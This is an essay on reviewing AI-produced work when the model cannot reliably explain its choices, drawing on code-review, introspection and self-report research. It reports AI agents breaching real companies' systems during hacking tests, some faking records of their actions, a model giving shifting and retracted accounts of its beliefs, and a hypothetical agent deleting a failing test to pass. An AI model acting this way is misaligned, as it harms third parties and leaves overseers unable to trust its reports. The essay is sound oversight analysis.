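# Reviewing work whose producer cannot be asked what it intended

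## What does a reviewer learn by questioning the author?

Review is the examination of a piece of work by someone who did not make it, usually before other people rely on it. Programmers review each other's code, referees check proofs, and auditors go through accounts. The artifact is the code change, proof, report, or record of actions under review, and the producer is whoever or whatever made it. A reviewer who finds something odd in a person's work can simply ask that person why they did it that way.

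The producer's reply may contain an intent, a rationale, or both. Intent is what the producer was trying to achieve with a choice. Rationale is broader and covers the reasons offered for the choice: the need behind it, the goal, the constraints, the alternatives the producer rejected, and the checks they made. People can construct a decent rationale even for something they did with hardly any intent.

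Increasingly, the producer is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text piece by piece. Its context is the text available to it at any moment, such as instructions, files and its own earlier output. A model becomes an agent when its developers let it act, for instance by running commands and editing files, and feed the results back into its context. Many models also write working text, called the chain of thought, before or between their answers and actions. Once a model has finished, it is harder to tell whether anything remains to question than it is with a human colleague.

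Suppose a model working as an agent on a company's payment service submits a code change. The service retries a charge up to five times when it fails for technical reasons, and the change lowers that limit to three. It also deletes a test, one of the small programs that automatically check that the service still works as it should. The change is short, so the reviewer can quickly see what it does, but not why the model made it. The bank may allow only three attempts. The test may have been obsolete, or it may have been failing and the model deleted it because that was the quickest way to make the failure go away.

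### What reviewers ask, and where they look

Code review is the best-studied setting for such questions. Bacchelli and Bird studied it at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed and interviewed 17 developers from 16 product teams, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Among the programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% proposed tidier or more readable code. In the second-largest group of comments, reviewers tried to understand the change by asking for its rationale, and authors supplied it.

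Bacchelli and Bird suspect that difficulty in understanding a change explains both why reviewers report few serious defects and why they ask many questions. Their interviewees named understanding as the main difficulty of review, and survey respondents rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding. This seems right. A reviewer can spot a badly named variable in the payment service without knowing what the retries are for, but has to know their purpose to see that three attempts are too few.

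To understand a change, the Microsoft reviewers read the author's description, tried running the code, and sent emails. They said they also talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. Some had little trust in the written description because authors announce one change and make several.

Two later studies followed reviewers at work. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers over video as they carried out 25 reviews from their own queues. In 23 of these, the reviewer began by gathering context. The title and description of the change came up in 21 reviews, the issue tracker (where a team logs bugs and requests) in 11, and the written discussion of the change in 10. The reviewers then compared the code with a solution they expected, and sometimes with an ideal one of their own. Five of the ten stressed how much it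 helps to agree on the solution with the author beforehand, so that they mainly have to check whether the code matches the agreement. Reviewers can thus do much of their questioning before the author writes any code.

In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) examined the order of reviewers' questions. One of them sat beside ten developers at a multinational software company through 34 reviews, and the team coded 1,159 segments of what the developers said and did into seven themes. "Why" and "what" questions dominated the opening phase, which concerned the context and purpose of the change and made up 27% of the segments. Questions about how the code worked, whether it could misbehave, and where it departed from expectations came later. Reviewers rarely returned to the opening questions, so a mistaken idea of what a change was for could easily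 affect the rest of the review.

These are small samples, and Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues left the exchanges between reviewer and author largely for later research. The range of 20% to 40% is therefore rough, and it comes from one company, where reviewers could walk over to the author's desk. There is much better evidence that reviewers want reasons. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Pascarella and others, who analysed reviewers' questions in open-source projects and found that rationale was one of seven main kinds of information reviewers needed. Rao, Tsay and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on Comments*, found something similar in 134 review comments about documentation. Of these, 70 aimed at clarification, and in about half of those the reviewer already understood the change and proposed an explanation for the author to add, often word for word, so that the next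 reader would understand it too.

### The fifteen parts of a "why"

"Why is the code like this?" can mean several things, and a reviewer may get a true answer to the wrong one. Al Safwan and Servant, in *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, a study from 2019, set out to learn what developers have in mind when they ask it about a commit, the unit in which programmers record a change. They interviewed 20 developers and surveyed another 24. Each interviewee first broke rationale down unaided, then saw a nine-part list drawn from earlier research and amended it. Al Safwan and Servant kept every component that at least one interviewee included in a final list, merged the near-duplicates, and arrived at 15 components under four themes. Applied to the invented change, they yield questions like these:

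| Theme | Components | Questions about the retry limit |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | goal, need, benefits | What was wrong with five attempts, and for whom? |
| Design | constraints, alternatives, selected alternative, dependencies | Does the bank cap attempts? Why not keep five and wait longer between them? |
| Execution | committer, time, location, modifications, explanation of modifications | Why now? Does any other part of the service read this setting? |
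| Evaluation | validation, maturity stage, side effects | What showed that three is enough? What did the deleted test protect? |

The list pools everyone's answers, so no single review calls for all of it. The interviewees disagreed about a few items. Three of the twenty struck "alternatives" from the list, and one of them objected that nobody implements the alternatives.

The survey answers show more clearly where an author is hard to replace. Version-control software automatically records who changed what, and where, and developers find these parts easily. They struggle most to find side effects and alternatives. They least often write down the alternatives, the reason for the option chosen, the constraints, and how mature the code is. More than half of the participants look for rationale at least several times a week, and 47% spend over half an hour on the search in hard cases. One said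 the time depends on how responsive the other person is. Another would give up if the records held nothing and the author had left the company or stopped writing code.

*Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits* (Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, 2022) extended the work with a further survey of 26 developers and listed eight reasons why people give up searching for a rationale. Personnel changes are one of the things that make a rationale hard to find. The participants were recruited through university mailing lists and personal referral, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession, but there is clearly a gap between what developers record and what they later need.

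### Five things an interview supplies

Questioning an author serves several purposes at once, but people seldom notice because one conversation covers them all. It helps to separate them because a substitute for the conversation may serve one purpose well and another not at all.

Most obviously, the reviewer learns missing facts about requirements. For example, the bank may have written to the company last month about repeated charges, and nothing in the code would show it. A tester at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that the biggest information need in review is what instigated the change. Asking the author is the quickest way to learn such facts, but they usually exist outside the author's head too, although Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, found that no single type of document held all of the rationale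 for the 63 commits they studied.

Questioning the producer also reveals which alternatives were rejected, since the finished work contains only the option that was chosen. If the producer tried longer waits between attempts and found that customers abandoned their purchases, the code doesn't show this, and a reviewer who can't ask may well propose longer waits. The reviewer may instead learn that the producer never considered the obvious alternative, which is often more useful to know.

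The reviewer also wants to know what the producer checked and how certain the results are. A producer who replayed a week of real traffic and one who only thinks the work should be fine might write the same description. In conversation, the reviewer can ask what was tested and which week of traffic was used, then decide where to spend the remaining effort.

An author's answers can also show signs of misunderstanding or bad faith. The reviewer treats these answers as evidence about the author, so a false answer can be as useful as a true one. An author who explains that the limit protects customers from locking themselves out of their accounts has confused payments with logins, and the reviewer needs to look much harder at the rest of the change. An author who becomes vague when asked about the deleted test also gives the reviewer evidence, though it is less reliable.

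Last, questioning the author gives the reviewer someone who stands by the answer. In 26 of the 34 reviews studied by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, the reviewer voted in favour, often while still asking for corrections, and the reviewers explained that they trusted the author to make those properly without another look. One reviewer saw who had written a change, recalled that this colleague had long been in charge of a test framework, and concluded that tests would probably be in place. People who expect to be asked "why?" also tend to prepare an answer, and sometimes change the code when they find they have none. A manager in the Microsoft survey valued review as a discipline of explaining code to one's peers, and thought the process mattered even more than the result.

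### Naur's argument that documents are not enough

The Danish computer scientist Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, thought reviewers would still need to talk to authors who had written everything down. In his view, the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds of how the program deals with some part of the world, and the code and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

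In Naur's central case, group A had built a good compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Group B wanted to extend it and received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of group B's major proposals failed to use facilities that were already in the compiler's structure and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B had instead planned patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over without group A's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

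From such experience Naur concluded that programmers know more than they can record, in at least three respects. They can say which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to, justify why each piece is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and so where to fit it in. Naur argues, roughly, that writing cannot capture this knowledge because a written justification appeals to some principle or estimate, and somebody still has to judge that it applies. That judgement depends on recognising similarities between situations, which people cannot reduce to stated criteria any more than they can the likeness between two faces.

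Naur's evidence is thin, consisting of two cases that he knew at first hand or from people close to the work. Part of his argument in principle is also dated, because software now recognises faces by criteria that nobody wrote down, so a skill without statable rules is not necessarily exclusive to humans. He is still right that an author can take up questions that the writers of the documents did not foresee, and this more modest claim is enough for the purposes of review. Naur also noticed that a modification may produce exactly the required behaviour and still ruin the design, so a reviewer who only runs the program will miss the damage.

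In the compiler story, the reviewers had the theory and the authors didn't. The same may be true of the payment service, if its reviewer has maintained it for years. A reviewer who has the theory asks questions mainly to find out how much of it the producer had grasped. In the opposite case, nobody on hand has the theory. Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory has dissolved, even if the program keeps running, and he held that a new team can revive it only by building the theory again.

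### What caused the choice, and what justifies it

Naur's programmers justify their code, which is different from reporting how they came to write it. A reviewer who asks "Why three attempts?" may want to know what actually led the producer to write that number, or what makes it the right number. Philosophers draw much the same distinction between explanatory and normative reasons, though in everyday talk people use "because" for both.

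Al Safwan and Servant's list covers both the developer's actual reasons and reasons that would justify the code. Their sample answer for a selected alternative is that the developer chose heap sort, a sorting method, because it saves memory and has a predictable speed. That could be a sound justification even if the developer chose heap sort out of habit. One interviewee removed validation from the list, arguing that it answers why the code is correct and so is not rationale.

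In some reviews, the reviewer needs only the justification. A referee doesn't need to know how a mathematician thought of a lemma; if every step of the proof follows, the theorem holds. If the bank's rules cap attempts at three and the reviewer can read those rules, then three is right whatever led the model to it. Even an explanation that the producer made up afterwards can serve as the justification, as long as the reviewer checks it.

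The cause of a choice matters when the reviewer cannot check everything and must extrapolate. Suppose the model lowered the limit because a test kept timing out at five attempts, and then also deleted the test. The bank's cap might still justify the number, but knowing the cause would give the reviewer a reason, which the justification alone does not, to search the rest of the model's work for places where it made tests pass by harming the service. Causes also matter where the rules concern motive. In many countries, an employer who rejects an applicant because of age has broken the law, even if the employer also had an adequate ground for the rejection.

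### How well people report their own reasons

For half a century, psychologists have doubted that people, including human authors, can state the causes of their choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which some feature of the situation influenced people who then failed to mention it or denied it. In the best-known one, passers-by in a shop judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone rejected the idea when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often answer such questions by drawing on shared beliefs about what would be a plausible reason. In support, they pointed out that outsiders given only a description of the situation produced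 much the same explanations as the participants.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, had people explain choices they had not made. The 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. When they missed it, they explained themselves fluently, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. The researchers named this effect choice blindness, and it also occurs with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two of people's answers in a survey on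 moral questions. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

These results have critics. In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks objected that position may have affected choices in the stockings experiment only indirectly. If shoppers examine a row from left to right and favour the latest pair when it seems no worse than the last, they are right to say that position was not their reason. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report accurately on what occupies their attention while they work, but make mistakes when someone later asks them for causes they never attended to. An engineer who spent two days on the retry problem, and has notes and failed attempts to look back on, is in a better position to explain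 a choice than someone who held a photograph for a few seconds, though nobody has measured how large that advantage is in code review.

Unreliable introspection undermines only part of what a reviewer learns from interviewing the author. Facts about requirements don't depend on introspection, and the reviewer can confirm them elsewhere. The same is true of most claims about checks, which leave logs. Recalling rejected alternatives takes ordinary, fallible memory of events, not insight into what decided the choice. A confused answer shows that the author is confused, however the answer arose, and a commitment binds whoever makes it. The reviewer does have less reason to trust the author's account of what caused a decision. The reviewer also loses some ability to detect bad faith, since someone who sincerely believes an invented reason shows none of a liar's unease.

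Suppose a human engineer had made the change to the payment service and says the bank caps attempts at three. The reviewer can look up the cap, ask what else the engineer tried, and go back to the engineer next month if payments start to fail. But perhaps neither of them can tell whether the engineer had the cap in mind when typing the number or only thought of it when asked.

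## What is left to question once a model has finished?

An engineer who has finished a code change still remembers some of the choices behind it, but after a language model finishes, only its weights and any saved text remain. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns text into predictions. Language models are stateless, meaning they handle each request using only what comes with that request, even when the chat product around them stores old conversations.

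### How a model produces an answer

When a request arrives, software assembles the context and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again for the next one, without changing the weights. In the payment service, the "3" was drawn this way, and "4" may also have been fairly likely.

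While running, the model computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent each token at each stage of the calculation. Later tokens depend on the activations of earlier ones, so the server keeps part of them in a cache to avoid recomputing them. It normally discards the cache when the session ends.

Losing the cache is not very serious, because the model can compute the same activations again from the same weights and text, apart from tiny numerical differences. Drawing the tokens is the only random step, and the drawn tokens are already in the text. Anyone who has the weights and the complete text can therefore restore the session almost exactly. But a model answers a later request only from the text that comes with it. If the reviewer opens a new conversation, pastes in the code change and asks why the limit is three, the model has only the code, the question and its general training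 to go on. Products with a "memory" feature also rely on the supplied text, because they store notes and insert them into later contexts.

### What the supplied text leaves out

The reviewer rarely has the complete text, and the chain of thought is the part most often missing. Some developers hide it, and others show a summary instead. In 2025, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models offered developers summaries but not the reasoning itself. The software may also remove the chain of thought from the context before the next turn, and the rules for this vary by model. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the chain of thought from earlier turns stays in the context by default, whereas earlier Claude models dropped it. A reviewer who asks a follow-up question in the same chat may therefore be questioning a model that no longer has the reasoning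 it wrote a minute before.

Long sessions lose more because of compaction: when an agent approaches the maximum length of its context, the software may replace the earlier part of the session with a summary so that the work can go on. Suppose the agent on the payment service spent its first hour watching a test time out, and the summary of that hour reads "adjusted retry settings, removed obsolete test". From then on, the model's only evidence about the test is the word "obsolete". It may repeat the word to the reviewer, and nothing left in its context would contradict it.

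### An explanation is a new sample

Let x be the task, c the chain of thought and y the artifact. The model first draws c from p(c | x), then y from p(y | x, c), where the bar means "given". Later the reviewer asks a question q. If the chain of thought is still in the context, the model draws its explanation e from p(e | x, c, y, q). Otherwise, it draws e from p(e | x, y, q).

In the second case, c has disappeared. Imagine two sessions that end in the same code change. In one, the model had read that the bank caps attempts at three; in the other, it lowered the limit because a test kept timing out. If the reviewer supplies only the task, the change and the question, both follow-up conversations put identical text before identical weights. The possible explanations and their probabilities are then the same in both, so the answer cannot depend on which session took place. The best the model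 could do is reason backwards:

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

A line of thought is more likely to have led to the change the more often the model thinks that way about similar tasks, and the more often thinking that way produces this change.

Even a model that reasoned perfectly from a change back to its possible causes would often name the wrong one. Suppose that, of all the sessions that would end in this change, 60% involve the timed-out test, 30% the bank's cap, and 10% a setting copied from another service. A model that knew these figures and drew its explanations in the same proportions would name the true cause with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If it always named the test, it would raise that probability to 0.60, but it would be wrong in every session where the bank's cap was the cause. Real models don't know these figures. They have also learned from a lot of text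 in which people give reasons that reflect well on them, and few engineers write that they changed a payment system to make a test pass.

A reviewer can see the effect of sampling by asking the same question in ten new conversations. Six answers might be that fewer retries protect customers from repeated charges, three that the bank sets a limit, and one that retries add load to the service. Each may be a decent argument for the number three, but the code came from a single session, and the answers add nothing about that session beyond what the code already shows. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, uses this variation as part of its case against the usual tests of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the output. Ten identical answers wouldn't settle the question either, because they would show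 which reason is most probable under the model given the change. A developer can produce such agreement at will by having the software always pick the most likely token.

The reviewer is better off if the model can still see its chain of thought, because it can then look up what it wrote. This helps only to the extent that the chain of thought contains the real reason for what the model did.

### The game of twenty questions

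*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the same point with a parlour game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks the object at the start, but a model told to think of an object without naming it can answer "yes, I have one" without having settled on anything. Each later answer only has to fit the earlier ones, and fewer objects fit them all as the game goes on.

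Their test is to give up, ask what the object was, and then regenerate the model's answer. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A player who had fixed the object in advance could not honestly do that. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turned the game into a web application for high school and undergraduate teaching, so students can watch this happen.

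Shanahan and colleagues note in a footnote that this shortcoming is easily repaired by having the model record an object in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Many current models write such a monologue, but it settles the object only while the software keeps it in the context. If the software drops it between turns, the model goes back to improvising. The code change differs from the game because the number three is in the file, and no later answer can alter it. The model may also have written down its reason for choosing three, or, as with the unnamed object, it may first put one into words when the reviewer asks.

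### Can a model notice its own earlier states?

While a session is open, a model has access to its own text and also to activations from earlier in the conversation. Those activations could in principle contain information that the model never wrote down. The question is whether models can report that information.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect a thought injected into their activations. Lindsey recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The prompt explained that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether the model detected one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and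 named the concept on about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have relied on noticing its own odd output. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. Injecting the same patterns also did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an author interview. Lindsey forced the model to answer with a random word, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. It more often said it had meant the word when Lindsey injected the matching concept into its activations on the text before the forced answer. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting the right concept after the answer. The model thus seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it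 intended a word. In the examples where it accepted the word, it also made up a reason for thinking of it. A reviewer would have heard a confident claim of intent that the experimenter had induced, followed by an invented explanation.

Other researchers have since repeated the injection experiment on models whose weights are public:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
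| Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* | Used a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and varied the question | It also named the concept 20% of the time, but performance collapsed on closely related tasks |
| Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection* | Injected only into the cache of an earlier turn, then stopped and asked | "Yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% once the prompt explained how a model might detect this; false alarms were 0.8% |
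| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) | Removed the model's learned tendency to refuse | Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3% |
| Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Added trials that manipulated the prompt and left the activations alone | Models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart |

The experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues matters most for an open session. They fixed the words of the first turn in advance and removed the injected pattern before asking about it, so the model could detect it only through the cached activations. The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. A model can therefore use information in the cache that is absent from the text. How well it does so depends heavily on the wording of the question. An explanatory document helped their main model,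 a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but reduced the accuracy of the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this is introspection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the models could only choose between "injection" and "no injection", those that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injection in these trials too. When given a third option for interference through the text, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain both results. That seems the safer reading for the open models, although Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

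Either way, a reviewer gains little. The experimenters planted a strong, foreign signal and asked about it directly. The reviewer wants to know about an ordinary state, such as what made three look better than five, and Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions. The reviewer also learns little from a denial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found the ability only in models that had gone through the later stages of training, and its result on refusals suggests that this training also teaches models to deny having noticed anything.

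### Models asked whether they wrote something

A more basic question is whether a model recognises its own work. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the model's side of a conversation and then asked whether the model had written it. Most of the insertions concerned harmless preferences, such as independent games or blockbusters, and argued against the model's consistent choice. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were placed, and never denied writing text that was its own. With stronger prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its chain of thought.

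The results were much messier for records of coding work, which resemble what a reviewer would have. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly everything, including most of its own successful runs. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more willing to claim successful runs than failed ones. Wang and colleagues also found that their testing software had left hidden formatting marks in some messages, and that Opus 4.5 cited these marks to justify its verdict. Any other reader of the file could have used the same evidence. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model deleted a test would do better to check the log than to ask the model.

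### Knowing one's habits without remembering the event

A model that has lost all record of a session still has the weights that produced the work, so it might know how it tends to decide, much as a person with amnesia might correctly say "I always check the bank's rules first". Researchers call it privileged access when a model's report about itself draws on something unavailable to an outsider who has the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposed a simple test. A model writes a sentence and then judges how much randomness the software used when drawing the tokens. A different model makes the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. If the second model is just as accurate, the first has shown only that it reads text competently.

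In a larger comparison of this kind, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, on behaviours such as giving in to a user's mistaken objection or breaking rules while acting as an agent, and asked each model to predict its own rates. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, predictions from a general description of the situation correlated with behaviour at 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28, and the average of what other models said about themselves did better still, at 0.35. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it reported less harmful behaviour than when asked about AI agents in general.

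Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking about single decisions. Eighteen models answered questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained each answer. Other models then predicted how the original model would answer for a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor.

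The two results are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts of how often a model would do something across many situations, while Mayne and colleagues asked which features of one case mattered and then varied those features. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems fair. A reviewer may therefore have some reason to ask the same model rather than a different one. The answer would still be about what this model tends to do with retry limits. The model might estimate p(c | x, y) somewhat better than others would, but it would still be guessing at c.

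### When nobody can put the question

All of this assumes that the reviewer can still run the model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because after the incident the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

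The investigators could not query the model, but they had unusually good records. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% the agents had faked the record of some of their actions, in small and obvious trials. An ordinary customer can usually query the model but cannot see its full chain of thought.

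Security was the reason in this case, but customers also lose access when developers retire old models. A product may also keep its name while the model behind it changes, so a reviewer who asks about last year's code change may get a fluent answer from a successor that has different weights, had no part in the work, and may behave differently.

### A producer that can start again from an earlier point

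Some gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts arose when the system reset the containers, the closed-off software environments in which the agents worked. METR explains that a reset also returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, while the messages it had posted elsewhere remained. The agent then continued with no memory of the lost period. This makes an investigator's work harder, but being able to return an agent's memory to an earlier state also gives reviewers something that no human author can offer.

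The state of a model's session consists of weights and text, both of which can be copied. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model's possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token, and note that a user can go back and explore other branches. The reviewer of the payment service could save the transcript up to the line before the model lowered the limit and start fifty copies from there. Each would begin in the state the original was in, with no record of what the original did next. The reviewer could change a line of the transcript and let the copies carry on with the work, or question one copy without affecting the others, whereas an engineer who had been asked about the deleted test would remember the question when asked again.

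To do this, the reviewer needs the original weights, the complete text up to the chosen point (including any hidden chain of thought), and a restored copy of the files and services the agent was using. Few reviewers outside the company that runs the model have all of these.

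## Does a model's later explanation match what it did?

To check whether a model's explanation is true, someone has to know how the model produced its answer, and usually nobody does. Small sums are an exception. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Two paths worked in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92. The other found only the last digit, using a learned rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens.

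The traced computation contained no such steps. The researchers traced a simplified stand-in for the model, so they may have missed something, but a hidden carrying procedure seems unlikely because the two paths already account for the answer. The model's account works as a justification, since anyone who follows it arrives at 95, but it is false as a report of what the model did. The model learned to add by predicting answers, and it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method, so a model can give a wrong explanation without hiding anything.

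In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute separately questioned models about much more serious conduct. In both cases, models had acted against real people or organisations during security tests, and the investigators could compare the models' answers with detailed records.

### Anthropic questions its own models

Developers often test a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a mock network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during such exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

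At the end of July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, and the evidence was that they kept writing this in their chain of thought. About six weeks later, Anthropic thought instead that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted having made strong claims about their beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A reviewer with a deadline could easily make the same mistake, because the stated reason is already in the transcript and testing it takes weeks.

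For the later assessment, the researchers questioned the models as well as reading their transcripts. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, added a message from a person, and had the model reply, as if someone had interrupted the work to ask about it. A copy questioned this way has all the context the original had at that point, but its answer is still a new sample.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, in a run of almost 1,900 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on a harmful plan about 40 actions later. It carried out the plan at about action 1,400 and then got into a real company's database. For nearly the whole run, the model described these surroundings as simulated in its chain of thought.

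The researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones. They showed separate copies of the model the result of each action, without anything that had come before, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and left the question aside for the other 27%.

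The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to give a verdict and the original did not. Part of the setting was in fact a simulation, so the 79% does not measure accuracy. But the forced verdict can explain only the 27% of cases where the original gave none. When the original gave a verdict, it was "simulated" about seventy times as often as "real", while the copies leaned heavily toward "real". What the model had already read and done must have changed how it interpreted new evidence.

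### The answer depends on when and how someone asks

The researchers then paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The answers changed a great deal over the run:

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the model settled on its plan | about 88% |
| Up to about action 170 | about 60% |
| Around action 250 | about 15% |
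| From the first compaction (about action 870), including when it carried out the plan | close to 0% |
| After the second compaction (about action 1,690) | about 40%, later about 30% |

As evidence accumulated that the internet was real, the model became less willing to acknowledge it. Someone who asked early and someone who asked at action 1,400 would have formed opposite ideas of what the model believed. Compaction also shifted the answers, down the first time and up the second, so the later answers depended partly on how a summary happened to describe the situation.

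Anthropic thinks the early peak suggests that the model knowingly took actions that might do harm. The model's answer to a question doesn't establish this alone, because the model may not have thought about the matter until asked. Here, the transcript supports the answer. At action 81, the model noticed signs that the internet was real. In the next step, it wrote that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

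The supposed audience also mattered. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with people. Alternatively, the word "private" may prompt a confession, since people in stories and memoirs often write private notes to admit something. Either way, at least one set of answers is inaccurate, because whether anyone reads a note doesn't affect whether a computer system is real. The model acknowledged possible harm at similar rates right after dangerous actions (13%) and after harmless ones (17%).

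When Mythos 5 conceded that its actions might do real harm, typically with a hedge such as a 10% chance, the researchers asked why it had gone ahead. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When pressed, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

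Anthropic concludes that at least one of two such contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This may be slightly too strong, because people sincerely revise estimates when asked to think again. The researchers also followed up only on admissions, so chance variation alone would produce some retreat from them. But "lazy hedge" is the model's own description of its first answer, and if that is accurate, the first answer was not an estimate. Language models sorted the answers, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between two conditions more than single rates such as the 56%.

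The reviewer of the payment service might ask whether the deleted test could have mattered, and the model might say there is a small chance. If the reviewer then asks why it deleted the test, and the model replies that the test was certainly obsolete, the reviewer has a firmer answer but no better evidence. A person who becomes more certain under questioning may have remembered something, but Mythos 5 often became more certain only because its previous answer had become awkward.

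### Admissions are not always better evidence

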